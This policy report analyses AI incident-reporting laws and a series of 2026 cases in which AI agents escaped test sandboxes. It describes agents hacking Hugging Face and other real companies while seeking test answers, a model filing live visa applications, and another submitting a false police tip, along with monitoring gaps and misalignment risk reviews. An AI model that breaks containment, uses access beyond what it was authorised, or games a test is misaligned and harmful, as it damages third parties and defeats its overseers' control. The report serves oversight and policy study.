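Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, restrict their sale in the EU and impose fines. A fine can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, several hundred times the maximum in California. A fine of that size could exceed what even a large company would lose by reporting an incident, provided the law clearly covers the incident.

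That proviso has not yet been seriously tested. Fischer and Presta write that OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office, which found the report inadequate. Reuters reported in early December, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month.

### Older laws that can apply to AI incidents

Some AI incidents fall under laws that Congress, regulators and state legislatures wrote for other purposes. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026), a Reuters explainer, describes the main laws.

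The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires public companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding it is material, meaning important to investors. The company must describe the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its likely effect on the business. Unlike the reports that California and New York collect, this disclosure is public, so it can directly support market discipline.

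The SEC's rule suits AI incidents poorly. It covers unauthorised events that endanger a company's own systems or the data on them. When a developer's agent breaks into someone else's network, the victim may have a cybersecurity incident to disclose while the developer has none. A test that goes wrong may also be too small to matter to investors in a company as large as Alphabet, Google's parent, even if it reveals a serious weakness in the company's controls. The deadline for disclosure runs only from when the company decides the incident is material, which the SEC expects it to do without unreasonable delay. The rule also does not apply to private companies. Anthropic filed for a stock market listing in October 2026, so the rule will apply to it if the listing goes ahead.

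All 50 states require companies to notify people when a data breach exposes certain kinds of personal information. Some also require notice to a regulator, and federal laws add similar duties for healthcare and finance. These laws apply to AI companies like any other business. But Fischer and Presta note that most of the reported attacks by AI agents did not expose personal data, so these laws would seldom have applied.

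The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, which could include a developer that conceals a known security weakness or makes false claims about its safeguards. This gives developers some reason to be careful in their public statements, though staying silent is usually safer than making a false claim. It does not create a general duty to report.

These laws still leave a large gap. A developer that discovers alarming model behaviour in its own tests may have no clear duty to disclose it if no data was breached, investors are not affected and consumers are not harmed.

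### The federal demand for reports

In September 2026 the White House's private framework for overseeing advanced models had no process for companies to publicly report real-world incidents that their models caused before release, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). A month later the administration appeared to go much further.

By then, President Trump had created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. On 9 October, after Anthropic told it about the visa applications and other incidents, the task force said that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm. "This notification and remediation process is not optional," it added. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) published the full statement in the Axios article *Anthropic breaches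 spark White House AI reporting mandate* and observed that it did not explain how the government would enforce the demand or punish a company that ignored it.

Read literally, the demand is broader than any of the statutes. It applies to AI companies of every size, covers incidents that cause no harm, and calls for immediate disclosure. The task force told Anthropic that it expected "full transparency" towards the affected organisations and the public. But it did not define an incident, so a company that wanted to comply would have to guess whether a model's failed attempt to leave a test environment counts.

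The statement's legal basis is weak. The task force has no statutory authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). The statement referred to a memorandum of understanding with the leading developers, which is the voluntary White House accord that Trump has called "morally binding". A developer that kept an incident quiet would therefore not break a law simply by defying the statement. Companies may well comply anyway, since they want good relations with the government and the task force's leaders, who include FTC chair Andrew Ferguson, run agencies with real powers.

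At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the task force adopted its charter and asked Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, to build a reporting system. As Stan (2026) describes in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, the system should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and "jailbreaks", which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting, but it began a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle the technology.

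In mid-November Michael was still discussing standard reporting protocols with the companies, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. The task force also considered how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report attacks that use AI (EconoTimes, *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting*, 2026). Reports from victims would be a useful check on developers because they could reveal an attack by an AI agent that its developer had missed or concealed.

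By December the administration was offering leniency instead of threats. A White House memo dated 7 December gives federal agencies 12 months to encourage companies to share information about cyber incidents they are not legally required to disclose. Stan (2026), in *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months*, reports that agencies will look for ways to reduce the liability companies can face for reporting, but companies will remain responsible for fixing the weaknesses they reveal.

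This safe harbour is limited. An agency can promise restraint in its own enforcement, but without an act of Congress it generally cannot stop a customer or a state attorney general from bringing a case. The memo also concerns cyber threats in general, so it offers little protection to a developer whose incident involves, for example, a model that deceived its monitors without attacking anyone.

### Bills before Congress

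At the end of November 2026, no federal law clearly required developers to report when their agents broke out of tests. One of several proposals in Congress would require AI companies to report dangerous behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight. Its sponsor called it a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill" (quoted by Merken and Scarcella). A Senate proposal would instead impose a duty of care and let the commerce secretary ask companies for evidence of their precautions.

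The most detailed bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), sorts developers into three tiers. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it in July.

| Tier | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | A model above 10²⁶ operations | Report incidents; publish a report on each new model |
| Large | Also revenue above $50m and at least $1bn of AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; commission a yearly compliance audit; register with the Commerce Department |
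| Very large | Also revenue above $5bn and at least $10bn of AI development spending over three years | Submit to continuing assessment by a licensed outside body |

The spending test covers companies that California's revenue test does not. A start-up that earned $20 million a year and spent $400 million a year on AI would be a large developer under the bill after three years, but not under SB 53.

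The bill's deadlines match New York's, at 72 hours in ordinary cases and 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The bill departs most from the state laws in its definition of an incident, which keeps the same four categories but removes the requirement of death or injury for the theft of weights and the loss of control. A developer would have to report stolen weights even if the thief had not yet used them. An agent that broke out of a test would arguably count as a loss of control, though the bill does not define that term and companies would probably contest that reading.

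Under the bill, fines could reach $1 million per violation, with each day counting as a separate violation. This change to California's formula could have a large effect. For the invented developer that would report an incident only if the fine for hiding it exceeded $40 million, the maximum fine would pass that threshold after 41 days without a report.

The bill requires two types of outside check. Each year, an auditor would check whether a large developer had followed its own safety framework. The auditor could have no financial stake in the developer, its pay could not depend on the result, and the developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit. Because a company with a weak framework could easily pass this audit, very large developers would also need an independent verification organisation to judge whether the framework and safeguards were adequate, including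 for models used internally. These organisations would report at least every six months, sending their findings to the government and the developer at the same time so that the developer could not revise them first.

The companies that signed the White House accord have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), but no statute requires them to.

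The bill would license verification organisations rather than models. Large developers would have to register and pay a fee before developing or operating a frontier model, but to register they would only have to provide names, addresses, owners and contacts. Incident reports would be confidential, though Congress and the president would receive an anonymised yearly summary. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the reports and to sue. There is a separate dispute over whether a federal law should also override state laws.

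### The rules side by side

| Rule | Who must report | Trigger | Deadline | Contents | Recipient | Confidentiality | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | Critical safety incident, mostly requiring harm | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger to life | Date, reason it qualifies, short description, whether internal use | Office of Emergency Services; police or similar for imminent danger | Exempt from public records law; anonymised annual summary | $1m per violation, for large developers |
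| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | As in California | Essentially as in California | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger | As in California | Office in the Department of Financial Services | As in California; summaries from 2028 | $1m, then $3m for later violations |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Providers of models above 10²⁵ operations | Serious incident | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | Under the Code: chain of events, root cause, corrective measures | AI Office | Officials must protect trade secrets | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher |
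| SEC cyber rule | Public companies | Material cybersecurity incident | 4 business days after deciding it is material | Nature, scope, timing, likely impact | SEC and investors | Public | Ordinary securities penalties |
| State data breach laws | Companies holding personal data | Exposure of certain personal information | Varies | Varies | People affected; sometimes a regulator | Varies | Varies |
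| Super Intelligence Force statement | All AI companies | Any incident involving their models | Immediately | Not stated | Affected organisations, the public and the government | None promised | None named |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | Critical safety incident, often without harm | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger | As in California, plus anything regulators add | Commerce Department; police for imminent danger | Confidential; anonymised annual summary | $1m per violation per day |

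Illinois shares New York's 72-hour deadline and essentially the same trigger.

### Other jurisdictions

Few other governments place comparable duties on frontier developers. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* covers the EU and nineteen places that host no frontier developer, and finds that only 22% of the relevant provisions are in binding law. Reports there mostly go through older channels, such as those for financial supervision or online platforms, so the duty to report falls on companies that use or distribute AI rather than on its developers. Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the sample's most demanding rules for AI providers.

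*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a Chinese-led report, reaches a similar conclusion by a different method. It assessed public information on 24 countries up to the end of August 2026 and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

Even the most developed regimes have some of the same gaps. A comparison of SB 53 and the EU's AI Act by Gomez and colleagues, cited in the twenty-jurisdiction study, found that neither law requires companies to report near misses. Neither lets an authority escalate a case because the harm would be irreversible, and neither has a way to add up related incidents that are each too small to report. A developer whose agents made ten minor break-ins in a month could therefore have to report none of them, even if together they showed that its containment had failed.

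## Did the rules work when AI agents broke out of tests in 2026?

Between July and October 2026, the public learned that AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had left their test environments and acted on other people's computer systems. Reporting laws were already in force in California and the EU, but none of these incidents became public through a mandatory report. According to GovAI, people heard about them from independent researchers, AI companies, government evaluators and the businesses the agents had breached.

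The dates suggest two separate problems. Most of the incidents fell outside the legal definitions, and developers often took weeks or months to notice what their own agents had done.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can attack software, on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research prototype. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and relied on isolation to keep them contained. The agents got out and went looking for the test's answers at Hugging Face. This timeline comes from OpenAI's technical report and from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026):

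- **Around 26 May:** An OpenAI team sees an agent using the internet without permission during earlier training.
- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace the activity to ExploitGym, but the staff on call advise that the test need not stop.
- **5 July:** A second alert leads responders to an internal software service that agents have taken over. OpenAI takes it offline, and restarts its cyber tests on 7 July.
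- **11–13 July:** Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's live systems.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face publishes an account of the intrusion, which it has found by itself and reported to law enforcement. It does not know whose model was responsible.
- **17 July:** OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the breach has affected OpenAI's data.
- **19 July:** A new alert shows OpenAI that its agents are behaving unexpectedly.
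- **20 July:** OpenAI connects its agents to the breach, tells Hugging Face and begins containment.
- **21 July:** OpenAI publishes its first account.

Hugging Face therefore found the attack about a week before OpenAI realized it was the attacker. Hugging Face could describe what had happened to its systems but could not tell whether a criminal was using a commercial model or a freely available one. Only OpenAI could explain that nobody had ordered the attack. A reporting system that relied on victims would have recorded a serious hack but not the failed test behind it.

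OpenAI disclosed more over the following weeks. In its first post, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally, and did not mention the alerts of 27 June and 5 July. A week later it added that the agents had used accounts on four other services. In the technical report, published on 26 August, OpenAI described the earlier alerts and conceded that some of the signals "could have triggered an earlier response". GovAI notes that OpenAI also notified EU authorities.

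### Was OpenAI required to report it?

Arnold and Llerena applied California's SB 53 to the breach in the month it happened. Three of the law's four incident categories require actual harm, such as an injury, and the breach physically hurt nobody. Only the fourth category, on models that deceive their developers, could still apply, and an incident must meet all three of its elements.

The first is that the model used deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The agents bypassed their restrictions and tried to pass OpenAI's test with stolen answers, which looks like cheating, but they may simply have been using every available means to solve the task. In July the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide their actions, and lawyers have no settled way to decide what an AI agent "intended".

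Second, the deception must have happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. Arnold and Llerena considered this element arguably met. The breach began in an evaluation, but one meant to measure hacking skill in a closed environment, and as far as they knew, OpenAI had not planned for an attack on a real company.

The last element, a materially higher catastrophic risk, is the hardest to satisfy. This breach did limited financial damage, far short of the mass casualties or billion-dollar losses that SB 53 counts as catastrophic. An agent that can break into a company without human help is plainly more dangerous than one that cannot, but most improvements in a model's abilities make it more dangerous to some degree.

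Arnold and Llerena concluded that the law arguably did not require a report. They also found its logic backwards, because an official could not decide whether the incident involved deception or a higher risk without the details a report is meant to supply.

California officials said the breach did not meet the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, said Governor Newsom should have accepted the stricter SB 1047, Wiener's original draft.

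A wider definition alone would have changed little. If SB 53 had covered the breach and OpenAI had "discovered" it on 20 July, the report would have been due on 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI disclosed the breach publicly. The report would have needed only a short description. Arnold and Llerena listed questions that a useful report should answer, including how OpenAI detected the breach, whether it had seen similar events before and how quickly it alerted those affected. OpenAI answered all three in August, although no state required it to.

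The result changes if the reporting duty covers the takeover of OpenAI's internal service, which the company's staff confirmed on 5 July. New York's 72-hour deadline would have required a report by 8 July, three days before the agents began to compromise Hugging Face. California's 15-day deadline would have required one by 20 July, a week after the agents finished.

Even the faster report would have prevented the breach only if someone had acted on it within three days. OpenAI's responders already knew more than a state office would have learned from a short form, and the company had resumed testing. The better argument for the reporting duty is that it might have forced a decision inside OpenAI. According to the technical report, the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand at the time what the communication between agents meant. A company that has to decide within 72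 hours whether to report an incident to the government is more likely to ask someone senior.

### OpenAI asks for a wider law

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI was the first major AI company to request changes to the law. OpenAI wanted SB 53 to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development.

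OpenAI proposed a narrow definition of a serious incident, which would require the model's conduct to be capable of getting past an outside party's security controls and compromising that party's confidential information. This would cover the Hugging Face breach whether or not the agents had deceived anyone. It might not cover the events of 5 July, when the agents had defeated only OpenAI's own controls. OpenAI could argue that the agents had not yet threatened an outsider, and a regulator could reply that agents able to take over one company's systems could do the same to another's.

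OpenAI's request is some evidence against relying on voluntary disclosure, since the company had just made a large disclosure itself. OpenAI also had a commercial reason for the request, because a wider law would require competitors to monitor for the type of failure that the company had already had to explain in public.

### What other developers found when they looked

Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. It searched 141,006 test runs and found three incidents within a day, according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It told the affected organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July.

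The earliest of these incidents happened in April. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but an error in the set-up had left them connected. In the most serious case, a model reached a database holding several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, a model put harmful software online, and it ran on 15 real computers. Anthropic managed to contact two of the three organisations before publishing, and neither had noticed anything.

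The first search missed a fourth incident. Anthropic found it in August while gathering records for METR, the independent evaluation group it had asked to review the case. The intrusion happened in January and went undetected for about seven months. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a much wider search that followed, which covered about 481 million records and found no further cases of similar severity.

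Rep. Casar, a Texas Democrat, and other members of Congress wrote to Anthropic on 10 August to request a detailed timeline and ask it to release its logs (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). According to a later letter from Casar's office, Anthropic's reply did not address whether anyone at the company or its testing partner had seen unusual activity before 23 July. That answer would show whether Anthropic had failed to detect the intrusions or, like OpenAI, had failed to act on a warning. The members could only ask again, because companies are not obliged to answer such letters.

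The testing partner, a security company named Irregular, also worked for OpenAI. On 29 July, two days after Anthropic contacted it, Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI models had broken into a real website during a test with a similar fault. OpenAI (2026) published this on 4 August. According to Constantin, Meta disclosed a breakout of its own within days of OpenAI's first announcement.

After reading OpenAI's announcement of 21 July, Anthropic checked its own tests and found intrusions that the victims did not know about. A confidential report to California might not have led to that check, because the state has no duty to warn other developers.

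Google is a counterexample. During a security test in May, its Gemini model guessed its way into websites belonging to three real companies, though Google says the model stopped each time. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026) notes that Google disclosed this only after the *Wall Street Journal* approached it, and that the news came out in September. Google had four months to publish, including the weeks when its competitors were disclosing their own incidents.

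### The UK government's test

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident. On 25 July it began an evaluation in which agents had to break into a simulated network. The institute had given them internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. Three days later its security monitoring detected unusual data transfers. The institute stopped the tests and contained the activity within about an hour.

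The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) identified 19 events in which agents went beyond the test's limits. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was responsible for two. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. AISI published its own report on 4 August.

This was among the quickest detections of the summer because the institute was monitoring the data leaving its systems. But it did not tell OpenAI until 3 August, six days after finding the problem. The state reporting laws apply to developers, not to the organisations that test models for them. Even New York's 72-hour period would not start until the tester had told the developer. The laws did not cover Irregular either in the incidents involving its tests. A developer that relies on outside testers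 can therefore comply with the law and still report late.

SB 53 would probably not have covered these events. They did not cause the kind of injuries the law requires, and its deception category covers only models that deceive their own developer, so an agent that tricks a stranger on the internet would not qualify.

### Visa applications and a false murder tip

On 9 October, Anthropic published a third set of incidents in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Some involved websites run by federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic had briefed the White House and notified each agency. It considered these incidents much less severe than the earlier intrusions and judged their effects minimal.

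A model filed 20 visa applications on the State Department's live website, one in May and 19 in August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). If Anthropic had noticed the first application and fixed the problem, it might have prevented the rest.

The false tip came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had asked to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and wrote in the tip form that it remembered someone who matched the description of a suspect, although the site gave no description. Anthropic's instructions prohibited actions such as creating accounts and buying things, but not submitting forms.

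Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September. It told the police on 7 or 8 October (accounts differ) and the public on 9 October. The police department called the delay "unacceptable", although its own systems had marked the tip as spam and nobody had investigated it.

Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip and then nine or ten more to notify the police, so most of the delay came before it knew about the tip. A 72-hour deadline that started on discovery would have brought the notice forward by about a week, while better monitoring could have brought it forward by more than two months.

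The police had an anonymous message in a spam folder and no reason to connect it with an AI company. They would probably never have learned where it came from without Anthropic, because only the company's records could show that.

### How long each incident took to surface

The table follows each incident from the event to its publication. Dashes mark missing dates or notices.

| Incident | Happened | Detected | Those affected learned | Notice to authorities | Published | Who brought it to light |
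|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | 11–13 July | By Hugging Face before 16 July; by OpenAI on 19–20 July | Found it themselves; OpenAI's notice came on 20 July | Hugging Face to law enforcement by 16 July; OpenAI to the EU later | 16 and 21 July | Hugging Face |
| First three Claude intrusions | From April | 24 July | From 27 July | — | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Fourth Claude intrusion | January | August | By 9 September | — | 9 September | Anthropic, while preparing for METR's review |
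| OpenAI models in Irregular's test | — | By 29 July | By 4 August | — | 4 August | Irregular |
| UK institute's test | From 25 July | 28 July | — | A government body ran the test | 4 August | The institute |
| Gemini website intrusions | May | — | — | — | September | *Wall Street Journal* |
| Visa applications | May and August | By early October | By 9 October | State Department and White House by 9 October | 9 October | Anthropic |
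| False police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 or 8 October | Police on 7 or 8 October; White House by 9 October | 9 October | Anthropic |

These rows do not add up to a meaningful total, because each organisation counted different things. Anthropic treated four test runs against the same company as one incident, while the UK institute counted 19 separate events in one evaluation. Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 actions in a single breach. Anthropic's wider search flagged 9.2 million records for closer review but found nothing else as serious as the four known intrusions. A report of thousands of AI security incidents could therefore refer to many separate breaches or to many actions within one breach. A regulator would have to define what counts as one incident before it could tell whether failures were becoming more common.

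### The European investigations

The EU has gone further than any US authority in following up these incidents. In October the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. The office had decided that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called the request the first test of the EU's rules.

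Formal investigations could follow in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report that cites people familiar with the plans (relayed in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had hit any organisations based in the EU. Its spokesperson said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

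The companies' best defence may be the AI Act's exemption for research. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers were disputing the exemption's scope in October. The exemption fits OpenAI's research prototype well, because the company says it never intended to release the prototype. It fits GPT-5.6 Sol less well, since that model was not a prototype, although OpenAI could still argue that the test itself was research.

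Bloomberg's sources said the Commission could get around the exemption by treating the incidents as evidence that the companies had failed to assess risks properly during their internal research. Because the case would concern the companies' risk management, the Commission might not have to prove that a breakout from a test is a "serious incident" under the reporting rules. Even if it won, the scope of the reporting duty could remain as uncertain as before.

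The inquiries already show one advantage of a mandate. When Anthropic left a question from Casar's office unanswered, the office could only ask again. The AI Office acts for a regulator that can impose fines, and it sent requests for information when it found the companies' voluntary documents insufficient.

### Voluntary disclosure or a mandate?

The companies published much that no law clearly required. OpenAI's technical report was far more detailed than anything SB 53 requires, and Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of records and published what it found. Supporters of voluntary disclosure can fairly say that the public learned more from these documents than it would have from California's form, even if the state had published the form.

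A disclosure is stronger evidence of a company's candour if the incident would otherwise have stayed hidden. OpenAI's role in the Hugging Face breach would probably have come out anyway, because the victim had published its account and gone to law enforcement, and its investigation had already found the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI still deserves credit for disclosing it quickly. Anthropic's disclosures are better evidence, because the organisations it reached had noticed nothing and the Philadelphia police had no way to identify who sent the tip. But Anthropic made its first disclosure when the industry was already under scrutiny, and companies may be less forthcoming when they are under less pressure.

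The table also includes only incidents that someone made public, so it omits any intrusion that a developer found in 2026 and did not disclose. Google stayed silent about such a finding for four months, so the other companies' openness does not establish that disclosure was the norm.

The existing mandates contributed little, which weakens the case for a mandate. A reporting deadline would have mattered most in the Google case, but only if the law covered intrusions that hurt nobody. In the Anthropic cases, nearly all the delay came before the company knew it had anything to report, so a duty to report would have done little without a duty to monitor. OpenAI itself asked California to impose a monitoring duty.

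Anthropic voluntarily went back through 481 million records, and it would have had less reason to do so if every discovery had carried a penalty.

According to Bot Mutiny, Conrad Stosz of the oversight lab Transluce, who used to run the US government's centre for testing AI models, called Anthropic's voluntary October report "encouraging" but said it underlined the need for independent verification. While preparing for an outside review, Anthropic had already found an intrusion that its first search had missed.

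## How well has self-regulation worked?

On 29 September 2026, ten days before Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the accord made self-regulation the federal government's main response to that summer's incidents. AI companies have made voluntary safety promises since 2023, so there is some evidence of how well they keep them. The chemical and nuclear industries have tried self-regulation for much longer, with very different results.

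### The White House accord

The accord fills two pages, one of them signatures. Companies that train and deploy frontier models agreed to set up four layers of control and audit, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as follows:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment, and stop it from hacking other systems.
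2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

These layers are fairly well suited to the failures of the summer. OpenAI's staff saw two alerts before the Hugging Face breach, and the company resumed testing. A separate team with direct access to the board might have objected. But a company can ignore good internal warnings. Basu notes that on the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

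In all four layers, information goes up to the board, but none requires a company to tell the government, the public or the victim of a break-in. The accord creates no new legal requirements, so a company that ignores it risks only embarrassment and the president's displeasure. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and the text says that legislators may eventually turn the measures into law. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while David Sacks, a Trump adviser on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

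By early December the accord was only two months old, too recent for a fair judgement of whether the companies had kept it.

### Rules that companies can rewrite

The accord has few details because the companies already had their own safety frameworks. A typical framework names a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice build a biological weapon, and sets a threshold for it. If tests show that a model has crossed the threshold, the company must add safeguards before releasing the model or, at the highest levels, before continuing development. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to write one.

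Companies can weaken the frameworks they write. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. The third version of Anthropic's framework dropped the company's commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not show that the risk was acceptable. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, criticised this change and that Amodei defended it as necessary for flexibility.

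Both companies faced the problem that stopping alone would mean a large sacrifice and might achieve little if others carried on. This is a good reason to doubt that any single company will keep a promise to stop alone, and a fair argument for applying the same rule to all companies.

OpenAI began rewriting its safety framework again after the Hugging Face breach. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that by mid-August the company's newest model, Astra, was close to the framework's "critical" threshold for hacking, and that OpenAI had introduced monitoring that added about 20% to its computing costs. OpenAI took this precaution although no law required it. But revising the rules when a model is about to trigger them can look like fitting the rules to the model. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and rated it "critical".

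Later that month, OpenAI cancelled the release of a newer version of Astra, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization" (Parks, 2026, *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*). OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported slowing part of their training to improve safety. Amodei also points to Anthropic's strict filters against biological misuse and its delay of a model named Mythos as measures that cost the company money. These examples show that AI companies sometimes restrain themselves at real expense, but outsiders rarely hear about a release that a company considered cancelling, so it is unclear how often a company with the same worries went ahead.

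### What the scores measure

Sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House in 2023 and 2024, including to test their models before release and to protect model weights from theft. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues broke the commitments into detailed criteria and looked for public evidence that each company had met them. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. The average for protecting model weights was only 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

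Good security is partly secret, so a company that protected its weights but published nothing about it would score zero here, the same as a company that left them unprotected. The study is better evidence that the commitments included no way to check compliance. Two years after the first companies signed, the public could not tell whether most of them had kept one of the most important promises.

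Later ratings are also low, though each measures something different.

| Rating | What the raters examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 2025 | Public evidence that 16 companies kept their White House commitments | 53% on average; highest 83% |
| Stelling and colleagues, December 2025 | 12 published safety frameworks, against 65 criteria from risk management in other industries | 8% to 35% |
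| Future of Life Institute, December 2025 | Safety practices of 8 companies, graded by a panel of experts | Highest grade C+ |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index, December 2025 | How much companies disclose about their main models | About 40 out of 100 on average, down from 58 in 2024 |

Stelling, Murray and colleagues calculated in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that a company would score 52% if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion, so the companies could improve considerably just by learning from each other. The researchers also found that almost no company had stated numerically how much risk it would accept, or said which abilities would make it pause development.

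The other two ratings call for some caution. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, and its grades partly reflect its view of what safety requires. The team behind the transparency index changed the criteria between 2024 and 2025, so greater secrecy among companies doesn't explain all of the fall. All four ratings predate the incidents of 2026 and the outside reviews that some developers have since allowed.

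### A self-assessment with an outside reader

Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it estimates the chance that its own models will contribute to a catastrophe. METR, the evaluation group that also reviewed the company's intrusions, has reviewed several of these reports. Those reviews are the best evidence so far of what outside review adds to a company's assessment of its own risks.

In the February 2026 report, Anthropic concluded that the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research and development, including AI research, was "very low". It based this partly on a survey about how people were using the model. METR (2026) objected that the sample was small and the questions crude, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model, but would probably have disagreed based on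 the report's evidence alone. It expected Anthropic to revise the public version in response.

In its next report, a 186-page document published in August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment, meaning models that act against their developer's intentions, from "very low" to "low". ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that the company also admitted to an eleven-month gap in a classifier, a filter meant to catch dangerous requests about chemical and biological weapons. A company that only wanted to look good would have left that out, but the people responsible for the safeguard took most of a year to notice that it was incomplete.

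Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the section on misalignment for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low as of July, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and on its training of the models to behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

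This is a weaker endorsement than "METR agrees" suggests. If a model is safe because it is not very capable, that assurance will stop applying as Anthropic makes its models more capable. A regulator who read only the conclusion would have learned that two organisations considered the risk low, but not that they disagreed about why.

Jurkovic and colleagues had read an internal version of the report, which included examples that Anthropic left out of the public version. Those examples led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested, so readers of the public version alone would have formed too favourable a view. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut parts of it but did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes at its request.

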